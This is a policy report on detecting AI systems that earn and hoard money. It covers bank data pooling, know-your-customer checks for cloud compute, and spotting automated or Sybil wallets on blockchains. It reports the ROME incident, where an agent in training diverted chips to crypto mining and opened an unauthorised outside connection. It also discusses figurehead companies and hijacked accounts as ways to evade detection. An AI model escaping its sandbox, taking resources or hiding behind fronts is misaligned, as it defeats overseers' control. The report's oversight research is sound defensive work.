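### What regulators had done by late 2026

In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no federal law on AI identity in the United States. It also noted that the EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could help meet this duty, but it is of little use to a bank when software, not a person, receives the payment.

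Singapore has published a model governance framework for agents. According to Davidovic and Tourpe, it advises organisations to assess the risks before using an agent, limit its powers and access to data, and decide when a human must approve its actions. These measures would make it more likely that somebody could stop a lawful agent. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, held a consultation in 2026 on how financial firms should adopt AI. According to Gong, the Board asked whether the proposed practices could cover agents.

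PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September, US lawmakers pressed Circle, which issues the USDC stablecoin, on the identity controls needed when software starts a transaction. On 16 November, financial officials in two distant parts of the world commented on similar problems, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026). One was how to hold institutions accountable for their own agents, and the other was how a bank can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

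An agent working for a figurehead could have a valid mandate for every payment even though nobody was able to stop it, so proof of authority does not establish control. Regulators who want labels to help with early warning would also have to require a named person who can pause the agent and a minimum period for keeping mandates. Both requirements would be cheaper to add while the card networks are still running pilots than after millions of agents are using the finished schemes.

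## Combining data across banks

A bank that has checked who can pause an agent may still know nothing about the agent's accounts at other banks. An AI system could therefore gather a large sum across several banks while each sees only part of it. Banks and governments have several ways to share data, but nearly all of them start only after someone becomes suspicious. The best-documented tests of wider data pooling used artificial data.

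### What each firm can see

Suppose the web-design company told its bank to expect about $40,000 a month in income. It later opened an account at a second bank to receive euros, and a third with a payment firm that many of its clients use. The company now receives $40,000 a month at the first bank, $30,000 at the second and $35,000 through the payment firm. Each amount looks normal for a company of this kind, but the total is $105,000, more than two and a half times what it told the first bank to expect.

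Many honest companies would look the same, and no firm in the example has failed to do its job. A bank sees payments to and from its own accounts. It may see a transfer to the company's account elsewhere, but not what happens to that money next or any income paid straight into the other account. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) points out that a bank also learns who its customer is mainly from its own dealings with them. The hub is the research arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

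Other organisations have different data. A card network sees card payments from many banks but not ordinary transfers. The operator of a national payment system sees transfers between banks but has no customer files. A tax authority may learn the company's total income, though often only once a year.

### Sharing that begins with a suspicion

An FIU can match names, addresses and account numbers in reports from different banks. This works well if at least two firms have reported the company or people connected with it. If all three firms find its payments ordinary, the FIU has no reports to match.

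US law provides two other routes, both in section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act. Under section 314(a), an investigator can ask FinCEN to send a suspect's name to thousands of financial institutions, which search their recent records and normally have two weeks to report a match. This could find all three of the company's accounts quickly, but the investigator must already have credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism. Section 314(b) lets institutions that have registered with FinCEN share information directly with each other to identify possible laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from liability for doing so. Sharing is voluntary, and a bank has to know which other institutions to ask.

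Singapore's version is COSMIC, a platform run by its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS). Bank of Cyprus' *EU Article 75* contrasts this state-led approach with the broader American one. COSMIC opened in April 2024 with six large commercial banks, which can use it to share information about a customer who shows enough warning signs. One of its first subjects was the misuse of companies, so it is the existing system best suited to detecting a figurehead company, as long as one bank has already noticed something odd.

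Hong Kong set up a taskforce of police, banks and regulators in 2017, and the police have operated a bank-to-bank platform since 2023. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), published by the city's banking regulator, the HKMA, measures the taskforce's work by the number of new suspicious accounts it has shared. Those accounts are linked to crimes the police are already investigating, so the figure is evidence of successful tracing more than of early warning. In the same document, the researcher Nick Maxwell says that most such partnerships worldwide still rely mainly on regular meetings between people.

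### The Dutch experiment and the new EU rules

In July 2020 five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, or TMNL, to try searching their combined transactions without a prior suspect. According to ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring*, they pooled a year of transactions in a pilot and planned to build one screening model in place of five. Each bank received alerts only about its own customers. Siegers, who was TMNL's chief executive and so not a neutral source, describes the aim in *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* as finding unusual patterns that no bank could see alone.

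The banks halted this work in July 2024 after deciding that TMNL's model was incompatible with the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, as O'Donoghue (2024) reported in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*. A Dutch newspaper had already described the conflict in February, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. The Dutch FIU called the decision "premature" (O'Donoghue (2024), in *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL*). According to The Paypers' *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* (2024), the banks said that the work had shown substantial potential, which is a much weaker claim than a detection rate, and that they would redesign TMNL for the new rules.

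Article 75 of the regulation, the European Union's *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024), sets out the new rules. Banks may form partnerships with each other and with public authorities, and may share identity records, transactions, risk ratings and suspicions. A supervisor must check each partnership before it starts. Members may share only what is strictly necessary for their customer checks and suspicion reports, and the article largely confines sharing to customers who carry a higher risk or whose risk a bank cannot judge without more information. TMNL's model probably failed this last condition, since it searched through ordinary customers' payments to find the suspicious ones.

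The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA (2026), plans to consult the public on guidelines in the first half of 2027, so banks may have little time to use the final version before Article 75 takes effect that July. Meanwhile, several European FIUs and banks are running a pilot in which they share information about specific cases under existing law. Dutch ministers described the pilot in a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering*, 2025) and expected its first results in 2026.

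### Analysing data without revealing it

Several techniques let firms learn from each other's data while keeping most of it private.

In federated learning, each bank keeps its own transaction data and trains a copy of the same model on it. The bank sends only the changes in the model's internal settings to a central server, which combines the changes from all the banks and returns an improved model. This way, a bank can learn what suspicious accounts looked like elsewhere, but it can't see that one of its own customers has accounts at other banks, so the banks would still judge the web-design company's three accounts separately.

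Encrypted matching can find connections between customers of different banks. Each bank converts its customers' identifiers into codes, and the system reveals only the codes that appear on more than one list. FIU.net, which links the EU's national financial intelligence units, includes a matching tool of this kind. Banks can also encrypt their queries. The *PETs Adoption Guide* from the CDEI, a British government advisory body, describes a 2021 project that let one institution query another's records without disclosing the query's sensitive details.

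Once firms know that they share a customer, they can calculate a total without disclosing their own figures. Suppose the two banks and the payment firm want to know the web-design company's monthly income:

1. The first bank splits its $40,000 into three random amounts that add up to it, such as $75,000, −$50,000 and $15,000. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other firms, which split their own figures in the same way.
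2. Each firm adds up the three amounts it now holds and announces the result. These might be $60,000, $20,000 and $25,000.
3. The three results add up to $105,000, the true total.

This is a simple form of secure multi-party computation. No firm learns another's figure from the amounts it receives, though two firms could work together to find the third's by subtracting their own from the total. Ant International uses multi-party computation for cross-border money-laundering checks, according to the company's account in DPEX Network's *Operationalising Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) from Theory to Scale*. Mastercard has presented a way to share fraud data between countries using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies Workshop Proceedings* (2025), which include Mastercard's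 case, conclude that organisations need stronger incentives to adopt such tools because the tools are expensive and the rules are uncertain.

Using a payment system's data is simpler, because its operator already holds records of transfers between many banks. The operator can search these records for patterns, using coded account numbers, and send each bank risk scores for its own customers. Each bank then decides whether to investigate.

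### Tests on artificial data

Projects Aurora and Hertha are the BIS Innovation Hub's two main tests of these ideas. Aurora simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, across 29 financial institutions in six countries. Its designers planted laundering schemes in which money passed through layers of accounts or entered as many small deposits.

Ordinary fixed rules, which each institution applied to its own data, found at most 25% of the launderers. The best system combined all six countries' data in protected form and used a model that examines networks of payments. It found about 75% of the launderers and produced 80% fewer false alarms.

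The threefold improvement came from both machine learning and pooling data across borders. Machine learning at single institutions already found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did and cut false alarms by about 40%. Pooling therefore multiplied detection by less than 1.5, but it also removed about two-thirds of the remaining false alarms. Federated learning without any pooling cut false alarms by 40%, no more than machine learning at single institutions did.

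The Aurora team tried to encrypt all the transaction data and analyse it without decrypting it, but this proved unworkable even with 70 gigabytes of memory. They instead encrypted the identifying details and added random noise to the transactions.

*Project Hertha*, a joint project of the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, gives a better idea of what pooling adds, because it gave banks and the payment system equally good software. It simulated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions. About 1% of the accounts took part in 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. The models were trained on seven types, and the other three were used to test how well they detected unfamiliar schemes. Every method flagged 1% of accounts, so choosing accounts at random would have found about 1% of the illicit ones.

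| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types seen in training | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The combined method found 12% more illicit accounts than the banks did alone, raising the share detected by five percentage points. The gain was greatest for schemes that spread across many accounts at different banks.

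These figures are much less impressive when the accounts sought are rare. In Hertha, the combined method flagged roughly as many accounts as were illicit, so about half of its flags must have been correct, which implies a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. If the same rates applied to the earlier example of 100 rogue accounts among 10 million, the combined method would flag 49 rogue accounts and about 51,500 lawful ones. About 0.1% of its flags would be correct, compared with 0.08% for the banks alone.

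A stricter setting improves precision. When the payment system flagged only its 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were wrong, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. At this setting, nearly 2% of the accounts flagged among the same 10 million would be rogue, but the system would miss about four in five rogue accounts.

Neither Project Aurora nor Project Hertha used real customer data in its tests. On its *Project Aurora* page, last updated in July 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub announced a second phase with real-world trials and asked for case studies, but it gave no results from live data. The Central Bank of Chile has since joined Hertha as a partner, according to the hub's *Project Hertha* page.

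### Money with no criminal source

Gains like these should carry over fairly well to a rogue AI that earns money through fraud, because it would have to move stolen money much as a human criminal does, and the models were trained on that kind of movement.

The results from Aurora and Hertha would probably carry over badly to an AI that earns money lawfully and lets it build up in several places. In Aurora, every laundering scheme began with illicit money and ended within 14 days. Hertha's warning signs included large cash deposits, rapid movement of funds and dealings with risky countries. A company that sells websites and keeps its earnings might show none of them. Network models also need payments that connect the accounts, and there may be none if the accounts never pay each other. Hertha left out business accounts, so it offers no direct evidence about figurehead companies.

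Nobody has any confirmed rogue AI accounts to use as training examples, and this problem is at least as serious. Hertha's models trained on labelled examples found 39% of illicit accounts from payment-system data, while models that looked only for anomalies found 6%, and 92% to 95% of the anomaly models' flags were wrong.

The trained models still found 31% of the new types from payment-system data alone, so they had learned something general. But the new types were also money laundering, so the models presumably learned what laundering schemes have in common. That would be of little use for detecting honest income with nobody in charge.

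A joint system would still help measure a company's size, by adding up its income across banks, and detect shared control, by finding the same director behind many companies. If an AI system paid for copies of itself from several accounts, the copies' payments might also form a visible network. Like the other signals, these would only be reasons to contact someone. Researchers could test the system by spreading simulated cases over several banks and checking whether it finds accounts that the individual banks miss.

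### Privacy and the spread of mistakes

Pooled data reveal far more about innocent customers than any one bank knows, and are an attractive target for hackers, corrupt insiders and hostile states. Encryption reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The BIS Innovation Hub accepts that encrypted records may still count as personal data, since someone with the key can identify the customer. It also accepts that attackers may be able to reconstruct transactions from the model updates in federated learning.

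Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one bank wrongly rates a company as risky and tells two others, all three may close its accounts. An investigator might then count a single error three times. Dutch ministers say that over-cautious banks already burden honest customers with unnecessary questions and some businesses and charities struggle to get an account.

Article 75 is meant to prevent this. A bank must assess shared information for itself before acting on it, and must record when that information contributed to a refusal or closure. The European Banking Authority has similarly advised that one firm's risk rating should not lead another to reject a customer automatically, according to Projective Group's *EU anti-money laundering package alert*. These rules are sensible, but supervisors may find them hard to enforce. According to the Dutch letter, banks often cite anti-money-laundering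 rules when they turn customers away for other reasons, such as commercial ones.

The privacy objection is strong for lawful AI-run companies. Pooling everyone's transactions would expose millions of customers, and nobody has shown that it would improve detection. Calculating one total, such as a company's combined spending on computing power, would expose much less and help identify the accounts that could fund serious damage. Even this would need a change in the law, because Article 75 and section 314(b) both allow sharing only in connection with money laundering, related crimes or terrorist financing.

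## Linking payments to purchases of computing power

A company's spending on computing power is worth monitoring because an AI system that supports itself has to pay for servers for as long as it runs, even if it has no staff, office or home. A bank might therefore learn more from seeing that a customer receives unexplained income and spends much of it on computing than from seeing either fact alone.

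New businesses often have income that their banks can't yet explain, and almost every firm pays for some cloud service, meaning computing rented over the internet. Unexplained income and cloud spending together match Qu and colleagues' description of an agent that spends its surplus on copies of itself. A bank could measure the share of an account's income that is spent on computing. A web-design company with employees might spend 5% of its income on servers and most of the rest on wages. If agents did all the work and nobody took money out, the share might be 60% or more. These percentages are guesses, because no bank or researcher appears to have published a test of the idea.

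### Lawful customers with the same pattern

Many AI start-ups would fit the pattern better than a rogue AI. A three-person company might receive a large transfer from an investor unknown to its bank, spend most of it on rented chips and have no sales. A researcher with a foreign grant or an animation studio renting servers to finish a film could look similar. The closest match to a rogue AI is a lawful business run by an AI agent whose owner reinvests the profits, because it has the same costs as a business that nobody controls.

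Even a rare pattern would produce many false alarms. If one in 1,000 of the 10 million lawful agent-run accounts in the earlier example had both features, banks would flag about 10,000 lawful accounts and at most 100 rogue ones, so precision would be no higher than 1%. Requiring both features would also remove fewer false alarms than it might seem, because a new AI company is likely to have both unusual income and a large computing bill.

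Most of these customers could clear themselves with a single document, such as an investment agreement or a grant letter, so the pattern is a reasonable way to choose whom to question. But a figurehead company that sells real websites can also produce invoices, and the bank would then see only a profitable company that spends heavily on servers.

### Computing that the AI doesn't pay for

An AI system can also run on computing power that someone else has bought, for example through a hijacked cloud account or on its principal's servers. The account holder's bank would see a familiar customer paying a familiar supplier, perhaps more than usual.

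The best-documented example is ROME, an agent built by an Alibaba-affiliated team, which attempted to mine cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' technical paper on building ROME, describes the incident. The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to score higher. The tasks involved running code and using software tools inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent's actions.

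Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers that were training an AI agent. The alerts were for attempts to reach the internal network and for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside hacker, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs. When they compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. It had diverted chips from training to mining and, in the case the developers found most striking, had opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside Alibaba Cloud. None of the prompts included instructions to do this, and the tasks didn't require it.

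The developers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of the training. They don't say how much the agent mined or describe it spending anything, so the incident is weak evidence that an AI would accumulate money. They responded by building training tasks with hidden security traps and teaching the model from examples of safe behaviour.

Payment data played no part in the discovery and probably could not have. The agent already had access to the chips, so it had nothing to buy. The developers say the mining raised their costs, but a bank would have seen at most a somewhat larger payment from a customer that already spent heavily on computing. ROME was also using computing power to make money, whereas a bank would be looking for money spent on computing power. Network monitoring detected the activity, although the firewall could not show that an agent was responsible. The developers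 established that by matching two sets of records, which was fairly easy because they had access to both.

### What each firm can see

When an AI system does pay for computing, several firms hold part of the evidence. The table describes the position in the United States.

| Firm | What it can see | What it usually can't see | Duty to report suspicions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card issuer | The customer's income, and the supplier, date and amount of each payment | What the customer rented or ran | Yes, if the activity meets the test for a SAR |
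| Large cloud provider | Account details, login addresses, data-centre location, type and number of chips, hours of use | The customer's income, code and data | No general duty |
| Company selling access to an AI model | Account details, the requests sent to the model and its answers | The customer's income and other suppliers | No general duty |
| Small hosting firm or reseller | Account details, type of server, volume of traffic | The customer's income, and sometimes who the final user is | No general duty |
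| Hardware seller | The buyer, the delivery address, and the model and number of chips | Anything that happens after delivery | No general duty, though some exports need a licence |

A bank learns little from a payment to a cloud provider. A $9,000 card payment to a large provider could be for AI chips, data storage or email for several hundred staff. Providers also commonly charge at the end of the month, so the payment may reach the bank weeks after the customer started using the servers.

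The provider knows about a customer's use as it happens. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud companies can easily calculate each customer's total because they charge for chips by the hour. They also warn that a provider may struggle to verify what the customer is doing. Training a model and running a finished one can both take a lot of computing, and some "confidential" cloud products make it technically impossible for the provider to look at the customer's data. The type of chips, how the customer connects them and the hours of use might distinguish training from ordinary running, but they wouldn't show whether anyone was in charge.

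Linking income to purchases of computing power would therefore require a bank and a cloud provider to combine what they know. The arrangements that let US banks share suspicions with each other are for financial institutions, so a cloud company can't simply join.

### Know your customer for computing

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make cloud providers check their largest customers, much as banks do. They credit Microsoft and other researchers with the basic idea, but theirs is the fullest early version. It would work like this:

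1. The government sets a threshold for the total number of calculations that a customer can buy before the checks apply.
2. The provider tracks each customer's use and starts the checks before the customer reaches the threshold.
3. It verifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and asks what the computing is for.
4. It keeps watching for changes, such as a customer using far more than the stated project should need.
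5. It reports customers who match a government list of high-risk features, and refuses those whom the law bars.

An unclear source of funding is one of the suggested high-risk features. The provider could ask the customer to explain where the money comes from and withdraw access if the answer is unsatisfactory. This would link income to computing power without bank data. In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. They recommend making sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. That should stop an AI with no legal identity, but a figurehead company is a legitimate legal entity and could explain its funding.

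The threshold is a bigger problem. Egan and Heim suggest starting at the amount of computing used to train models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, so that the checks would affect only a handful of developers. A provider can calculate a customer's total from its own records:

total calculations = number of chips × calculations per second per chip × seconds of use

An advanced AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so a server with eight of them could perform about 2 × 10²² in a month at full speed. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. One such server would take about 80 years to reach that total, while 1,000 would take a month. The scheme could therefore detect a very large group of copies on one account, but not the first few, which an early warning would need to catch. Egan and Heim designed it for the training of powerful models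 and excluded the computing needed to run them.

They also draw some discouraging lessons from banking. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties until the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Some bank customers then arranged their transactions to stay under the published reporting thresholds, and cloud customers could do the same. Cloud providers would need to pool information to notice this, but competition law may restrict what they can share.

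### The state of US rules

No US rule yet requires cloud providers in general to check their customers in this way. A 2021 executive order told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers, and the department did so in January 2024. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* describes a broad proposal that covered even services for looking up web addresses and included audits and possible criminal penalties. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Even if finalized, the rule would have missed a figurehead company with an American owner.

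More recent bills are mainly about China. The Commerce Department doesn't treat cloud computing as an export, so a foreign company that can't legally buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 to let the department control remote access, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill went to the Senate and does not appear to have become law. The IAPS policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

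*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) describes a second bill, the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June. It would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers connected to US adversaries. Its sponsors say that existing law prevents companies from giving customer records to the government. The Stored Communications Act, which governs such disclosures, has an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, but unexplained server charges would be very unlikely to qualify. A US cloud provider that suspected a customer was a rogue AI could close the account, but it might break the law if it volunteered its records to an agency. The bill would remove that risk only for customers suspected of ties to US adversaries.

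Microsoft has asked for something closer to the original proposal. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published on 8 December, cites recent loss-of-control incidents and calls for wider KYC checks. These would apply to customers using the most computing power or the riskiest model capabilities, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026). They would cover intermediaries and continue after a customer gains access, which would improve on a single check at sign-up. Microsoft also wants providers to report questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Microsoft is one of the largest cloud companies, so it could bear the cost more easily than most of its competitors. Its president, Brad Smith, wants Congress to act in the first half of 2027, but KBY Technologies relays reports that the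 White House would probably veto such a law.

### Export controls as a precedent

The US government has linked payments to particular goods before. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, FinCEN worked with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, not the Bank for International Settlements) to find people evading US export controls. The two agencies sent banks joint alerts in June 2022 and May 2023. The first contained nearly two dozen red flags and a list of goods of particular concern, according to *Export Controls Evasion Is Target of New Tool*. The second added common evasion patterns, more red flags and the customs codes of nine high-priority types of goods. In November 2023, FinCEN and BIS extended the effort to evasion worldwide, with a focus on advanced technology, and gave banks a set phrase to include in their reports.

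FinCEN announced in September 2023 that the reports banks filed in response to the first two alerts indicated almost $1 billion in suspicious activity. This figure measures what banks suspected, not proven evasion or goods that the authorities stopped. Matthew Axelrod, then the bureau's top enforcement official, predicted that the new phrase would lead to "even more" investigations and trade restrictions (*New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads*, Export Compliance Daily, 2023). That implies the earlier reports had led to some, though he was promoting his own programme. Lawyers warned banks in Mondaq's *BIS and FinCEN Issue a Joint Alert on New Reporting Key Term* that law enforcement would review every report with one of these phrases, whereas millions of other reports are not reviewed. That review may be the most useful part of the precedent for an early-warning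 system.

The method should work fairly well for physical AI chips because they have customs codes, and a bank that finances a shipment may see the invoice and transport documents. Rented computing has no customs code because nothing is shipped. Card networks could partly fill this gap by creating a separate merchant category for AI chip rentals, which would let banks see how much each customer spent on rentals, but not what they used the chips for.

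The comparison fails because paying for computing is legal, whereas evading export controls is not. Banks therefore had a clear reason to report evasion, and investigators already had suspects and trade routes to start from. FinCEN also has no confirmed cases of self-supporting AI from which to write red flags.

### Whether computing is easier to block than money

There is a good argument for focusing on sellers of computing power, with banks in a supporting role. An AI can hold money in many forms, but every copy has to run on a machine. If a bank freezes an account, the servers may keep running until the next bill is due, whereas a cloud provider can switch them off at once. Egan and Heim similarly argue, in the context of export controls, that the government can't recall a chip after it goes abroad, but a provider can cut off remote access at any time.

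The difficulty is that small rentals are available from many small hosts as well as the few giant cloud companies. The i2Coalition, a trade body that responded to the Commerce Department's proposal in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), represents cloud providers, data centres and web hosts, most of them small or medium-sized. Bank-style checks would be expensive for such firms. The $150 that surveyed banks spent per alert is more than half of what a host earns in a year from a customer who rents a $20-a-month server.

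Small rentals matter less than this suggests, because a cheap server can't run a powerful AI model by itself. An agent on a $20 server normally has to send its requests to a company that sells access to a model, and that company can read them and cut the agent off. An agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, escapes that company's control but needs much more hardware. According to The News International, Smith argues that customer checks at cloud providers could add a safeguard for open-weight models. These checks may become less effective, since Egan and Heim expect more efficient software to reduce the computing power needed for a given ability.

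Large rentals of AI chips are therefore probably easier to block than bank payments, but small ones are not. A sensible rule would apply to rentals far smaller than GPT-4's training required, perhaps to anyone renting 100 or more advanced chips at once. The provider would ask where the money came from and who could shut the system down, then have that person demonstrate a shutdown. The rule would affect many honest start-ups but almost nobody renting an ordinary web server. With the customer's consent, their bank could confirm the source of the money, so cloud companies would not need everyone's payment records. For an agent like ROME, which used chips its developers already had, the provider would be questioning people who believed they were in control.

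## Finding autonomous agents on public blockchains

An AI system can also earn and save cryptocurrency and use it to pay for computing power. Banks would not see these payments, but most blockchains would record them publicly. Analysts have spent years searching these records for automated accounts and for wallets that share an owner. Their results are the best available guide to how a search for AI-controlled wallets might go.

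### What the ledger shows and hides

For each transaction, a blockchain such as Ethereum publishes the sending and receiving addresses, the amount, the time, the fee and any program it ran. An address is a string of characters derived from a cryptographic key. The ledger doesn't show who holds the key, whether a person or a program used it, or what the payment was for. It also doesn't show what happens inside an exchange, which usually pools its customers' money and tracks their balances in its own books. A few blockchains, such as Zcash, can also hide amounts and addresses.

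Analysts begin by grouping addresses that probably have the same owner. A new Ethereum wallet needs ether, the network's currency, to pay fees, and usually gets it from another address. If one address funded 500 new wallets, and all 500 later sent what they had left to a single address, one person or company probably controls them. Software can represent these transfers as a graph and pick out the closely connected groups. Analysts have to remove exchanges from the graph first, because thousands of unrelated customers withdraw money from the same exchange address.

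Analysts then try to attach names to addresses. *Airdrops* (Messias, Yaish and Livshits, 2023) identified 3,569 exchange addresses by combining public lists of labelled addresses with a search for addresses that receive tokens from unusually many accounts, which is typical of exchanges. Finding the owner of a private wallet is harder, because investigators usually need a payment between the wallet and an exchange, and then the exchange's customer records. If an agent earned and spent its money without using an exchange, analysts could know its whole financial history without knowing who or what it was.

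### Telling bots from people

Early bot detectors used fixed rules to recognise particular kinds of trading. Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024), in *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, tried machine learning instead. They counted an account as a bot if a program had prepared and sent at least one of its transactions without human oversight. Their examples were all 270 accounts that sent transactions in two blocks (batches of transactions) in September 2022. Two people labelled each account as human or bot, and a third settled their 31 disagreements, giving 137 bots and 133 humans.

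The researchers summarised about two weeks of each account's activity in 83 measurements. The most useful were the timing and frequency of transactions and the fees the account offered. One measurement, which they called "sleepiness", was based on the longest pause in each two-day period, since people have to sleep. Their best classifier was right 83% of the time, with a precision of 87% and a sensitivity of 77%. These figures imply that it mistook about 12% of the human accounts for bots. The sample was small and drawn from accounts that appeared in two particular blocks, and such accounts are busier than most.

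Some of the easiest bots to group together were wallets that exchanges use to hold and collect customers' money. Exchanges have staff and, in many countries, regulators, so an account can be clearly automated and still act for someone who is easy to find.

*Why Does My Transaction Fail?* (2025) applied a similar method to the Solana blockchain. The researchers trained a classifier on 200 hand-labelled accounts, and it then labelled 803,136 others as bots and 1,359,772 as human. When they checked 194 of these by hand, they found six mistakes. Three were people who had traded very fast on a single day, and three were bots that made few but steady transactions. That is an accuracy of 97%, but if 3% of the supposed bots were really people, the classifier mislabelled about 25,000 people as bots. The missed bots are more worrying for an early-warning system, because a small AI-run business might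 also make a few regular payments.

High scores can also come from shortcuts. Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), in *Modeling Decisions in Blockchain Analytics*, sorted 15,813 Ethereum wallets into ordinary users, trading bots and Sybils. Before training their models, they removed transactions with services that would give the answer away, such as a marketplace used mostly by human collectors. Their best model then classified 87% of wallets correctly, compared with 62% for always guessing "ordinary user". The model that found the most Sybils caught 59% of them but misclassified 18% of ordinary users.

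Scrambling the order of a wallet's transactions hardly changed the results of one of their models, so the model was apparently relying on which kinds of transactions a wallet made and how often, rather than detecting anything like a plan. These data end in May 2022, before AI agents commonly had wallets, so neither this study nor Niedermayer and colleagues' tested the kind of software an early-warning system would look for.

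### Sybils in token giveaways

Cryptocurrency projects often reward early users with free tokens in giveaways called airdrops, which were worth $4.56 billion in 2023, according to Messias and colleagues. Since rewards usually go to addresses and not to people, an operator can collect more by running many wallets. One operator used more than 20,000 accounts to qualify for a giveaway by the ZKsync network. Projects try to remove these duplicate accounts, known as Sybils, before they pay out. Their efforts are large tests of whether analysts can detect wallets under common control, although nobody has a complete list of which wallets share an operator.

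Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, held its giveaway in March 2023. The Arbitrum Foundation explains that analysts mapped all the transactions on the network, looked for large, densely connected groups, and merged the accounts in each group into a single recipient. The final list had 625,143 addresses. DL News' *Hacker poised to pocket 2.8 million tokens in ‘compromised’ Arbitrum airdrop* reports that outside analysts counted 148,595 Sybils still on the list, due to receive 21.8% of the tokens. The outside analysts may have made mistakes too, so their count shows that the two methods disagree more than it measures how many Sybils the first one missed.

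Shortly before the payout, one address sent small amounts of ether to 1,660 previously unconnected wallets. A risk adviser told DL News that many of them were stolen. The stolen wallets' histories would have looked genuine because real people had used them, and the link appeared only when the thief prepared to collect the tokens. An agent that took over its principal's wallet would also inherit a genuine history.

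LayerZero, whose software connects different blockchains, took a more aggressive approach in 2024. Nearly six million addresses had used its system. In its announcement, *Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024), the company offered Sybils 15% of their planned tokens if they reported themselves within 14 days. The owners of more than 100,000 addresses did so, according to ForkLog's *LayerZero Labs Halts Public Hunt for Sybil Attackers* (2024).

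LayerZero Labs' own analysts initially flagged over two million addresses. Qureshi reports in *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List* that they then tightened their criteria to avoid accusing real users and published a preliminary list of about 800,000. The change removed about 1.2 million addresses from suspicion, a fifth of all those that had used the system. Part of the difficulty was that the company's definition of a Sybil included anyone who had used certain popular applications or moved one cent back and forth between blockchains, either of which someone with a single wallet could do.

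LayerZero also offered members of the public who exposed a Sybil 10% of the tokens planned for it. LayerZero's rules required each report to list at least 20 addresses, prove that one person or organisation controlled them, and use a method unlikely to misclassify real users. Within hours the company had received over 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals, and it paused the scheme. Some users complained of deliberately false accusations. The chief executive suggested a deposit of about $60 per report, according to ForkLog. The number of appeals doesn't measure how many accusations were wrong, because a real Sybil had as much to gain from appealing as an honest user.

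Better methods may find more. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (Liu, 2025) describes a detector from the exchange Binance that combines the transfers around each wallet with the dates of important events, such as the wallet's first transaction and its participation in the airdrop. In a test on 193,701 addresses, 12% of them Sybils, the detector's precision and sensitivity both exceeded 90%. If both were exactly 90%, the false-positive rate would be about 1.4%, or about 140,000 false flags among 10 million lawful wallets.

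Another method can link wallets that have never exchanged money. Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), in *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum*, wrote each wallet's history as a string of symbols and compressed it with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Two similar histories take up little extra space when compressed together, because the program stores their shared patterns only once. The distance between histories x and y is:

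NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

Here C is the compressed size, and xy is the two histories joined together. If two histories compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately but 550 together, their distance is 0.3. If they compress to 880 bytes together, the distance is 0.96, which means they have almost nothing in common.

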